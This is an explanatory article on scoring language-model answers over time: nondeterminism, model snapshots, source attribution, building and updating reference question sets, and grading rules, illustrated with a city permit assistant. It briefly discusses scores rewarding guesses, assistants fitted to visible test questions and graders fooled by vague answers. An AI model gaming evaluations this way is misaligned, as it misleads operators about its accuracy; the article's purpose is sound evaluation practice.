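# Measuring the accuracy of language model answers over time and tracing answers to their sources

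## What is scored and what is traced

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People now ask these programs questions they would once have typed into a search engine or asked a clerk. Whoever runs such a system needs to know how often its answers are correct and whether that share is rising or falling. They also need to be able to trace a given statement to its source, which might be a web page, the system's instructions, or the text the model learned from.

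For example, a city office might have an assistant that answers residents' questions about permits using 300 official pages. Every week, staff ask it the same 400 questions, for which they already know the correct answers. These questions and answers are the office's *reference set*. A *reference answer* is the answer, or range of acceptable answers, used to mark a response. For a question about waiting times, it might be "ten working days", with "two weeks" also allowed. The *grader* marks the responses, and can be a person, a simple rule (such as checking whether the response contains "$85") or a second language model. With 400 questions, one changed mark moves the weekly score by a quarter of a percentage point.

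GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for official guidance, is a much larger system of the same kind. Its public record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes test questions that each come with an "ideal answer", and a mixture of human and automatic graders. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, but assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met every standard for published content. Many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10% is not a count of false statements.

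### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which *token* comes next. A token is a word, part of a word, number or punctuation mark. To answer a question, the model takes all the text it has been given and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

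The pick is usually a weighted random draw, and a setting named *temperature* controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

Suppose the text so far is "A fence permit costs $", and the only candidates are 85, 60 and 100, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the correct fee is $85, about one in three residents who ask the same model the same question will get a wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "85" rises to 87%. At a temperature of 0, the software picks the candidate with the highest score.

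On most commercial services, answers are not repeatable even at a temperature of zero, though in principle they should be. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can affect the total: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. For a long time people blamed this rounding, together with processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Horace He and collaborators gave a better explanation in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, Thinking Machines' research blog, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out their argument. A provider's server handles several customers' requests in a batch. When the size of the batch changes, the software may add the same numbers in a different order, which shifts the raw scores very slightly. If two tokens had nearly equal scores, the shift can change which one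 ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Willison (2025) quotes the article's conclusion that varying load on the server is the main reason. The permit office can therefore get a different answer on Monday because other customers sent more requests that day.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's account of the same work, reports 80 distinct outputs from 1,000 identical runs, and identical outputs once the arithmetic no longer depended on the batch. The wording can differ without changing the fee. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the shifts token by token and found them negligible where the model gave a token a probability near 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers are affected less because they have fewer tokens at which the text could diverge. Answers should therefore be most likely to change from one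 week to the next on questions where the model was already close to undecided.

Some models no longer let operators set the temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, and OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* records the same restriction for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Operators can learn how much such a model's answers vary only by asking the same question several times.

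### Snapshots and product names

An answer can differ by chance or because the model itself has changed, and the product's name does not reliably show whether the model has changed. A *snapshot* is a dated version of a model that its provider says will not change. For example, the GOV.UK Chat record names the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-20250514, where the last eight digits are a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards have no date but still refer to fixed versions, whereas the undated names of some older models are aliases for the most recent snapshot.

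OpenAI openly changes the model behind the name "chat-latest" to match the one currently in ChatGPT, and did so in June, August and October 2026. Changes inside ChatGPT can be harder to see. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe how the company accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who chose the same model and setting got less computation than before. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT that March, existing conversations continued with newer models.

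An office that wants comparable weekly scores should therefore ask for a snapshot by name and record which one it used. The same snapshot can still behave differently over time. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a name stay the same, but not the software around them, such as the safety filters and the code that draws the tokens, and it warns that updates to this software occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, kept the models' names, and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. OpenAI also regularly retires older models, which then accept no more requests, so anyone who keeps scores for long enough will have to compare across a change of model.

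### Where a claim can come from

The *context* is everything the model receives with the question: instructions, documents, examples and earlier turns of the conversation. *Retrieval* is the step that searches for documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. According to the DSIT record, GOV.UK Chat's software splits about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, then looks for the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model. The permit office's assistant works the same way on its 300 pages. The model receives only a few passages for each question, so if the search misses the right one, the model has to answer without it.

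*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses how a model produces an answer as a single probability, P(*y* | *x*, *E*, *M*, *T*, *θ*). This is the probability of output *y* given the user's prompt *x*, external material *E*, the model *M*, its training data *T* and the weights *θ* learned in training. Anything in the answer must come from at least one of these five inputs. The content of a claim can come from the prompt, the external material or the training data.

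The first is the training data. It ends at a cutoff date, which for GPT-6 Astra is 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Models*. If the city raised its fence fee on 1 July, that model can give the new fee only if the fee is in the context or the model guesses it. The training data may well contain the old fee. GOV.UK Chat's developers sensibly instruct the model to ignore what it learned in training, but the instruction doesn't change the weights, so tests are needed to show whether the model follows it on a particular question.

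Documents in the context are the second place, and for a system with retrieval they are where the answer is supposed to come from. The third, which is easier to forget, is the set of worked question-and-answer pairs that developers often put into the context to show the model what a good answer looks like. This set is called an *in-context training set* because the model learns from it without any change to its weights. The model can pick up facts from the examples as well as style. If one of the permit office's examples mentions a $60 fence fee, that figure is in the context every time a resident asks about fences, whatever the official pages contain. The DSIT record lists "previous question and answer examples" alongside official content as material GOV.UK Chat uses to generate its output.

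### Support and contribution

Researchers have used "attribution" both for finding a source that supports a statement and for finding the material that led the model to make it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines the two separately, calling the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

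A source supports a claim if a reader can verify the claim from the source's text. Worledge and colleagues list several tests for this. The strictest is an exact match, where the words of the claim appear in the source. A valid paraphrase restates part of the source and is true in the same circumstances. The loosest test, entailment, requires only that the claim follow from the source. For example, if a page contains the sentence "Fences over six feet need a permit," the answer "Your seven-foot fence needs a permit" fails the exact-match test but passes the entailment test. All of these tests compare only the two texts, so the result doesn't depend on which model or person wrote the answer.

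Contribution, by contrast, depends on the particular model. A source contributed to a claim if the model would have been less likely to make the claim without it. Worledge and colleagues first define this for training data, comparing the model with the same model trained without the source. Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model without a certain document would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the exact figure would be missing. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because only the units differ. The methods available when they wrote measured the change in the model's *loss*, which rises as the model gives the original answer a lower probability. This is a less direct measure of contribution, because loss can change without any change in the answer's meaning.

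For material in the context, we compare the model's original answer with the one it gives when the document or example is left out. This takes far less compute than retraining the model. A single repeat proves little because answers vary anyway, so the definition requires a claim to become less likely rather than to disappear.

A source can support a claim without having contributed to it. For example, a model may produce the moon's diameter from its training data, and a separate program may then find a NASA page with the same figure and cite it. A reader can use the citation to check the number, but it doesn't show how the model produced it. Worledge and colleagues also point out the reverse, that methods for tracing influence can pick out training documents whose content has nothing to do with the answer.

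Whether support or contribution matters depends on who is asking. A resident about to pay a fee needs to know whether a source supports the answer. An employee who has to stop the assistant from quoting the wrong fee needs to know what contributed to the answer, because a page that only contradicts it doesn't show what to fix. The two are easy to confuse. The DSIT record describes the links below each answer as the pages that "have informed" it, which is a claim about contribution, but encourages users to open them to verify the answer, which tests support.

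### Four answers about a fence permit

Suppose the fee for a fence permit rose from $60 to $85 on 1 July. Reference answers also go out of date, so staff updated this one the same day. Here are four answers the assistant might give in August.

| Answer | Cited source | Correct? | Does the source support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 | Current fee schedule, which lists $85 | Yes | Yes |
| $85 | Page on street-stall licences, with nothing about fences | Yes | No |
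| $60 | Old page on fences, which still lists $60 | No | Yes |
| $40 | "Permit Bulletin 14", which does not exist | No | No |

The weekly score rightly counts both $85 answers as correct. But a resident who opens the street-stall page cannot confirm the fee, and staff cannot tell whether the figure came from the fee schedule, a worked example or somewhere else. If it was a lucky guess, next week's answer may be different.

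The $60 answer would pass a citation check, because the page does list $60. Retrieval found a page on the right subject and the model reproduced it faithfully. A better model would very likely make the same mistake, so someone has to correct the page or remove it from the collection. Bulletin 14 is a different kind of fault, because no page contains it. The model produced a plausible title in the same way as it produces any other text. An operator can address this without changing the 300 pages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) credits clear instructions and a fixed format for the model's input and output with preventing invented links.

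The same article lists "groundedness", meaning that responses strictly follow the retrieved content, as a separate criterion from factual accuracy. Separating the two is right, but the team verifies facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an error on GOV.UK could meet both criteria. To catch the $60 answer, the permit office has to take its reference answers from a source other than the pages the assistant reads, such as the fee order.

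New York City's chatbot for business owners shows another combination, a wrong answer with a relevant source. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that the city had promised information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In an example from Wilkins's *Fight City Hall*, the chatbot answered a question about tips by presenting official information about tip reporting and wrongly concluding from it that employers may keep a share of their workers' tips. Checking that the cited page exists and deals with tips would not have caught the error; somebody had to compare the conclusion with the text. Reporters did so in 2024, and the city took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

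## Writing reference questions and keeping the answers correct

If 12 of the permit office's 400 reference answers are wrong, an assistant that answers every question correctly will score 97%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's public test of 4,326 short factual questions, were faulty in some way, even though two people had agreed on every answer. Other reference answers are correct when written but become wrong later, as "$60" did when the fence fee rose on 1 July.

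### From a resident's question to a reference answer

The office should begin with questions that residents have asked, drawn at random from a full year of its records, with names and addresses removed. A sample from spring alone might be mostly about fences. The number of questions it needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect. SimpleQA, by contrast, was designed to be a hard test, so it includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% of the final set correctly, but that figure doesn't show how often it answers ordinary questions correctly.

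Each question should have only one correct answer. Wei and colleagues had their writers ask "what year" rather than "when", and "which city" rather than "where", since the Obamas met both in Chicago and at a law firm. The office has less freedom to reword questions, because residents do write "how long does a permit take?" and tidying that up would make the test easier than the job. It can instead keep the resident's words and list every acceptable answer. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) did this in *FreshLLMs* for FreshQA, a set of 600 questions about current facts, by collecting variants such as other names for the same person and other date formats.

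Staff should record the source of each answer (the fee order, not the web page that the assistant reads), the date from which the answer is valid, and a date for checking it again. FreshQA has a review date for every question and excludes questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) offers a finer scale for setting such dates, with twelve classes from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". A language model assigned the classes to the paper's 4,031 questions and matched human judgement on 76% of a sample, so its labels are only a starting point. The right class also depends on circumstances for over a quarter of the questions. A permit fee may stay the same for years and then need checking every week while the council debates its budget.

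A second employee should then answer the question without seeing the first employee's answer. SimpleQA dropped a question if the two people disagreed or if their sources all came from one website. It then gave 1,000 of the remaining questions to a third person, and the automatic grader marked 56 of that person's answers wrong. The grader was at fault in 15 cases and the third person in 13. The other 28 came from problems with the data, such as a question about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying. Since half of the disagreements were not caused by the data, someone should investigate each one before deleting a question.

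A language model costs less than a person as a second reader, but it is less reliable. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) had GPT-5.1 write questions from news articles, answer them again from the same articles, and check them against a list of rules. A person still rejected about 15% of the questions that passed.

The set should also avoid near-duplicates. Ten wordings of the fence-fee question test almost the same thing, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get them all wrong. If a tenth of residents ask about fences, a tenth of the set should still be about fences, but those questions should cover heights, boundaries and waiting times as well as the fee. Staff need to state how close a number must be to count as correct. The fee has to be exactly $85, but an answer about how many permits the city issued last year could reasonably be off by 1%.

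Part of the set, perhaps 100 of the 400 questions, should stay private. The people who write the assistant's instructions should not see these questions, and nobody should copy them into the worked examples in the context. If the score rises on the other 300 questions but not on the private ones, the developers have probably fitted the assistant to the questions they could see. Published questions may also end up in a later model's training data, though there are ways to test for this. The set should have a version number that changes whenever a question or answer changes.

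### How SimpleQA went from 4,326 questions to 1,000

Researchers at Google later went through SimpleQA again and kept fewer than a quarter of its questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, report how the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, moved at each step. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two percentages:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and *b* is the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost all of them, so its F1 is very close to its plain accuracy.

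| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
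| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numeric answers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, or 2.7% of the test. A model that had learned those dates from one good list could gain almost three points. To find such groups, the team compared the questions by meaning, as retrieval compares a question with passages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They treated questions above 0.77 as too similar. They also compared the questions' wording, giving rare words more weight, and reviewed every match above 0.4 by hand. The permit office would probably need a higher cutoff for meaning, because all of its questions are about permits.

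The first three steps removed 1,662 questions and changed Gemini's score by less than a point. Duplicates do more harm when something changes, because one fact or one gap in the model's knowledge then affects the marks on many questions.

Two of the larger cuts had little to do with whether answers were correct. The team removed 809 questions because the websites behind them had opted out of certain uses by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. It removed another 637 to balance the set, in which a third of the original answers were dates. Balancing makes sense for a general test of knowledge, but an office that wants to know how well it serves residents should keep the mix of questions that residents ask.

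Haas and colleagues removed only 145 questions for conflicting sources, but these were 12% of the questions remaining at that stage, compared with the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two teams applied different tests, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that when Haas and colleagues chose which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Good models are also marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong, so selecting for difficulty also tends to select faulty questions.

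The rise from 56.5 to 58.4 did not involve removing any questions. The grader's original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure. When a model answered that 8,333 UN Volunteers had served in 2019, and the reference answer was 8,282, the grader marked it wrong. Under the new reference answer, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. The team required an exact match for counts up to 50 and for quantities that are exact by nature, and allowed about 1% either way for most numbers up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. Without the exception for exact quantities, a permit office that followed the 1% rule would accept $84.50 for an $85 fee.

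In the last step the team removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, and Gemini's score fell back to 55.6, half a point from where it began. The two scores are close because correcting the answers had made the test easier and choosing harder questions had made it harder again.

### What wrong reference answers do to scores

Errors are more common where few people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a public test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts and several language models check every question. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some of the revised questions already had correct answers and needed corrections only to their written solutions.

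Seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points on the full corrected set, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the team had changed the question or its answer. Correcting these questions also reversed the order of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, from a Gemini lead of 19.0% to 14.4% to a GPT-5.2 lead of 52.5% to 48.9%. Errors in the questions and reference answers had therefore lowered every model's score, but not equally.

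The size of the gains is partly due to how the team found the errors. Reviewers saw where the models' attempts disagreed with the reference answer, so a wrong reference answer that the models also gave was less likely to be noticed. But experts made the final decisions, and the paper's example corrections are convincing. In one, the original answer to a computing question presented rounding differences on particular hardware as a property of the algorithm.

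An office cannot do this for every question, but it can use models' results to decide which questions to recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, reviewed the multiple-choice exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong reference answers, both in a high-school exam. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models were not given.

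Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a single underlying ability explains most of a model's results. They work out what that implies for each question and flag the questions that don't fit, such as one that weak models answer correctly and strong models miss. Across nine public tests, experts found problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions they reviewed.

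Both methods can overlook a mistake the models share. If the reference answer is still $60 and the assistant also answers $60, nothing looks wrong. Staff should therefore recheck a random handful of the questions the assistant passes, as well as those it fails.

### When correct answers go out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how far five well-known public tests had fallen behind the world. They considered only *time-sensitive* questions, those whose answers can change. For *N* such questions, let *y<sub>i</sub>* be the reference answer to question *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>*\* the answer that is true today, and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* the model's answer. Their two main measures are:

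- drift score = (number of questions where *y<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *y<sub>i</sub>*\*) / *N*
- misleading rate = (number of questions where *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>*\* and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *y<sub>i</sub>*) / *N*

The drift score is the share of reference answers that are out of date, so it does not depend on the model. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the up-to-date answer and is marked wrong for it.

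Suppose 40 of the permit office's 400 questions are about fees, deadlines and opening hours. On 1 July, ten of those answers change and nobody updates the reference set, so the drift score is 10/40, or 25%. The assistant gives the new answer to eight of the ten questions and the old answer to the other two. The misleading rate is 8/40, or 20%. The weekly score now counts eight correct answers as wrong and two wrong answers as correct, which makes it six marks, or 1.5 percentage points, too low. When somebody corrects the file, the score will rise by 1.5 points even though the assistant hasn't changed.

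Jiang and colleagues found that drift scores as of July 2025 ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. The misleading rate ranged from about 8% to 24% across the eight models they tried. Age alone does not explain the drift, since Natural Questions and BoolQ both date from 2019, and SelfAware, from 2023, had drifted slightly more than Natural Questions.

The exact figures call for some caution because "today's answer" came from an automatic web search. Reviewers judged that the search's answer matched the evidence it had found in only 89.5% of a sample, so some of the apparent drift must be search errors. The figure for BoolQ is especially hard to believe because its questions are yes/no, and even random answers would disagree with the reference answers only about half the time. Outdated reference answers are still a real problem. SelfAware's answer for the world's most populous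 country is still China, so a model that correctly answers India loses a mark.

BoolQ also comes with a passage of text for each question, and some of these passages are old. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than the old reference answers when it wasn't given the old passages, but matched the old answers more often, by 12 percentage points, when it was. The permit office's outdated page on fences could have the same effect, and if the reference answer were also outdated, the wrong answer would be scored as correct.

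The old answer is worth keeping when a new one replaces it. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores both answers and adds questions about places the reform did not affect. If the office records $60 as the former fee, a grader can tell an outdated answer from an invented one such as $40. Staff can also compare scores on questions about fees that did not change in July. If those scores fall too, the new fees cannot fully explain the drop.

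### Fixed, refreshed and newly generated questions

There are broadly three ways to run a reference set over time: keep the questions and answers fixed, keep the questions but update the answers, or write new questions for each round.

SimpleQA is a fixed set of questions. Its writers had to choose facts that would not change, and could not add "as of 2023" to questions about facts that might. This makes scores from different years easy to compare. But a fixed set cannot show whether an assistant keeps up with new information, and it becomes less useful as models improve or learn the answers. Haas and colleagues note that models with access to web search score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so it now measures only how well a model answers without search.

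FreshQA reuses the same questions and updates their answers. The project's FreshLLMs page listed a version dated 28 October 2024, with the next one due a week later and older versions still available. This design can catch an assistant that still quotes last year's fee, but a score can fall because either the model or the world has changed. The questions also become familiar to models. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer 74% of FreshQA without internet access, including 47% of the questions with fast-changing answers.

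*LiveSearch* (2026) stores each question as a small program that looks up the answer in financial data, so the reference answer is always current and the wording never changes. Over three consecutive days, 70% of the answers changed. A city whose payment system already holds every fee in a database could do the same for its fee questions, so nobody would have to remember to update the answers.

New questions are the best protection against memorised answers. LiveNewsBench uses questions drawn from recent news, with new ones planned every quarter, and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 20.5% on it without the internet. New questions can also be produced cheaply. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated and checked 2,350 questions from one day's news for $4.21. People who reviewed samples found that every answer they checked was correct and 92% of the questions were clear. The rejected questions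 included "When was George Foreman born?", because the answer was in that day's news but had been available for decades.

The operator loses control over how hard the questions are. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) builds questions from the differences between two dated copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts. It used the same method to produce one batch from changes in late 2021 and another from changes in mid-2025, then tested the same models on both. Two small models, averaged over several ways of prompting and searching, scored 29% on the older batch and 12% on the newer one. The models had probably learned many of the 2021 facts in training, but the newer questions may also have been harder in other ways, and we can't separate these effects using the scores alone. If an office had used the older batch in spring and the newer one in autumn, its measured accuracy would have fallen by more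 than half with no change to the system.

Automatic generation also takes its subjects from the news or a database rather than from what residents ask about. For the permit office, a fixed list of real questions with refreshed answers is a sensible main test. Each quarter, the office can add a few dozen recent questions from residents and report them separately, to check that the main list still resembles the questions it receives.

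### Version numbers and changeovers

A score means little unless the office knows which questions and answers produced it. OKBench gives every question set a signature containing the name and version of the model that wrote the questions, the settings used, the date and time, and a random identifier. LiveSearchBench records a *hash* of its source data, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. The permit office can label each version of its question set with a version number, a hash and a short list of what changed. Each question should also have its own permanent number. LiveSearch's daily records of each question show that total accuracy can stay flat while many individual results change.

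The list of changes should distinguish corrections from updates. If the reference answer for waiting times was "ten working days" but the rule had always been fifteen, every past score is slightly wrong. Staff should re-mark the stored responses against the corrected answer and revise the scores. The change to the fence fee is an update, so an answer of $60 from June should stay marked correct, while the same answer from August is wrong. The "valid from" date lets a program mark each week's responses against the answer that was correct at the time. The office can do this only if it saves the assistant's full responses as well as the marks.

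When the questions themselves change, the office should run both versions in the same week, with the same model, settings and grader. Suppose it also plans to change its model at about that time. It then needs four scores:

| | Version 1 of the questions | Version 2 of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 86% |
| New model | 92% | 90% |

If the office had switched the questions and the model at once, its chart would have stayed at 90%, and staff would have concluded that nothing had changed. The full table shows that the new questions are harder and the new model does better on both versions. The office has to collect these scores before the provider retires the old model. One week of scores may not be enough, because answers vary from run to run.

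The two series cannot be joined by subtracting four points from all the old scores, because the gap between the versions is four points for one model and two for the other. Real revisions also change different models' scores by different amounts. Haas and colleagues scored 13 models on the old and new versions of SimpleQA with the same grader. The average hardly moved, but changes for individual models ranged from −4.4 to +2.9 points. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. The team had favoured questions that GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model got wrong, which probably explains much of this. A correction calculated for one model may therefore be wrong for another. This also applies to revisions of other public tests, such as the 2026 revision of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

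The safest chart has a separate line for each version of the question set, and the lines overlap for the weeks when both versions were in use. If managers insist on one continuous line, staff can draw it using only the questions that have the same answers in both versions, with one grader for all the responses. That line will be noisier because it uses fewer questions, and it will leave out whatever the new questions were meant to cover.

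## Marking answers and correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the permit office's grader marks 328 of the 400 responses correct one week, a raw score of 82%. The assistant's true accuracy could be about 84% or about 80%, depending on how often the grader marks wrong answers correct. So the office has to choose a marking method and then find out how often its marks are wrong.

### Rules and language models as graders

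The cheapest way to grade answers is to apply a fixed rule. Exact match, which compares the response with the reference answer character by character, works for permit codes and yes/no answers, but it marks "eighty-five dollars" wrong when the reference answer is "$85". A looser rule that accepts any response containing "$85" also accepts wrong answers such as "The fee is $850" and "The fee is no longer $85". For numbers, a program can extract the figure and check that it falls in the accepted range, if it can identify which figure is the answer. This is harder when the response contains several numbers, as in "The fee rose from $60 to $85 on 1 July".

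Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by giving the model a list of answers to pick from, but a model can often find the right answer from the list alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%.

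They recommend using a language model as the grader, giving it the question, the response and the reference answer, and asking it whether the response matches the reference. They tested this on mathematics problems that a program could check exactly, and measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, while multiple choice scored 0.26.

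Chandak and colleagues found that, on questions with answers in ordinary language, recent graders that had the reference answer agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. When the strongest graders did not have the reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were marking wrong answers as correct. The researchers kept only questions with a single correct answer, so their results do not cover questions like "How can I speed up my application?" They also did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague answers.

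### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Wei and colleagues used three marks for SimpleQA to separate wrong answers from responses that don't answer the question. A response is *correct* if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge such as "I think it's $60". Otherwise it is *not attempted*, as when a resident asks about the fence fee and the response is "Please call the permit desk".

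Let *c*, *i* and *u* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and *N* their total. There are four common scores:

- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- accuracy when attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)
- F1, the harmonic mean of these two = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *u*)
- penalty score = (*c* − *wi*) / *N*, where *w* is the number of marks lost for a wrong answer

Haas and colleagues' results for two models on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified show how much the choice matters. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always guessed.

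| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 192 | 278 |
| Incorrect | 163 | 691 |
| Not attempted | 645 | 31 |
| Accuracy | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 54.1% | 28.7% |
| F1 | 28.3% | 28.2% |
| Penalty score, *w* = 1 | +2.9% | −41.3% |

Gemini has higher accuracy, and Claude has clearly higher accuracy on the questions it attempted. Their F1 scores are level, even though Gemini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. An office that looked only at F1 would miss this difference and treat the two models as interchangeable.

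F1 also rewards guessing. If a model answers one more question with a probability *q* of being right, it adds 2*q* to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator, so answering raises its expected F1 whenever *q* is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 28% gains from any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right. This threshold is lower than the one in Wei and colleagues' proof, which shows that answering raises expected F1 when the model is more than 50% sure.

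An extra answer raises the penalty score only if *q* is more than *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 50% for *w* = 1, 75% for *w* = 3 and 90% for *w* = 9. The service's staff should choose *w* before they see the scores, based on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If they think one wrong fee does as much harm as three right answers do good, *w* is 3.

The prompt can change these results as much as the formula does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs public tests on many models, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of SimpleQA Verified's questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI has told models since 27 August 2026 that wrong answers carry no penalty, using an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test". It chose the wording by trying nine instructions on 12 models. Among the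 models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which under this prompt measures how many facts a model can produce when told to guess. This compares what models have learned more fairly, but it no longer measures whether a model declines when unsure. Epoch AI was right to retire the scores from before the change. The permit office should run its weekly test with the same prompt it uses for residents' questions. An occasional extra run with the guessing instruction could also help, because a large rise in accuracy would mean the assistant is declining questions it could have answered.

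### Marking each response ten times

Some responses are hard to mark under any rules. To find them, Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original grader mark each response ten times at a temperature of 2, which makes the grader's second choice come up more often. They then read the responses whose ten marks varied most.

The grader was inconsistent in marking responses correct or incorrect when they gave the right answer and then added to it. For example, when asked who governed Assam for a few months in 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa but also gave the dates of his whole term. The grader was also inconsistent with approximate numbers, such as when a model wrote that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour and the reference answer was 200.

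In other responses, it was unclear whether the model had attempted the question. In one, the model wrote that it could find no footballer of the given name in the major databases. In another, it wrote that the television series *Severance* never states how long a character had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven years, so this response could be either a refusal or a false claim about the series.

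The new instructions tell the grader to judge only the part that answers the question and to ignore additions unless they contradict the reference answer. They also include more examples of ways a response can decline to answer. The original instructions counted multiple guesses as incorrect, such as "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie" for a question about Barack Obama's children. The new ones count them as not attempted unless the response settles on one answer, so a list of guesses no longer loses marks under a penalty score.

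For the permit office, marking each of 400 short responses ten times would cost little money, and staff could read the 20 responses whose marks disagree most. This method cannot find mistakes that the grader makes every time. If the grader always wrongly accepts "$60 to $85" for the fence fee, all ten marks will agree. People can find those mistakes only by marking a sample themselves.

### Long answers

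A single mark is too crude for a question such as "What do I need to send with a fence application?" Suppose the reference answer lists four documents, and the assistant lists five, of which three are right. Its *precision*, the share of the documents it listed that are right, is 3/5. Its *recall*, the share of the required documents that it listed, is 3/4. The harmonic mean combines these into one score of 2/3, but staff should look at the two separately, because listing an unnecessary document wastes a resident's time, while omitting a required one gets the application rejected.

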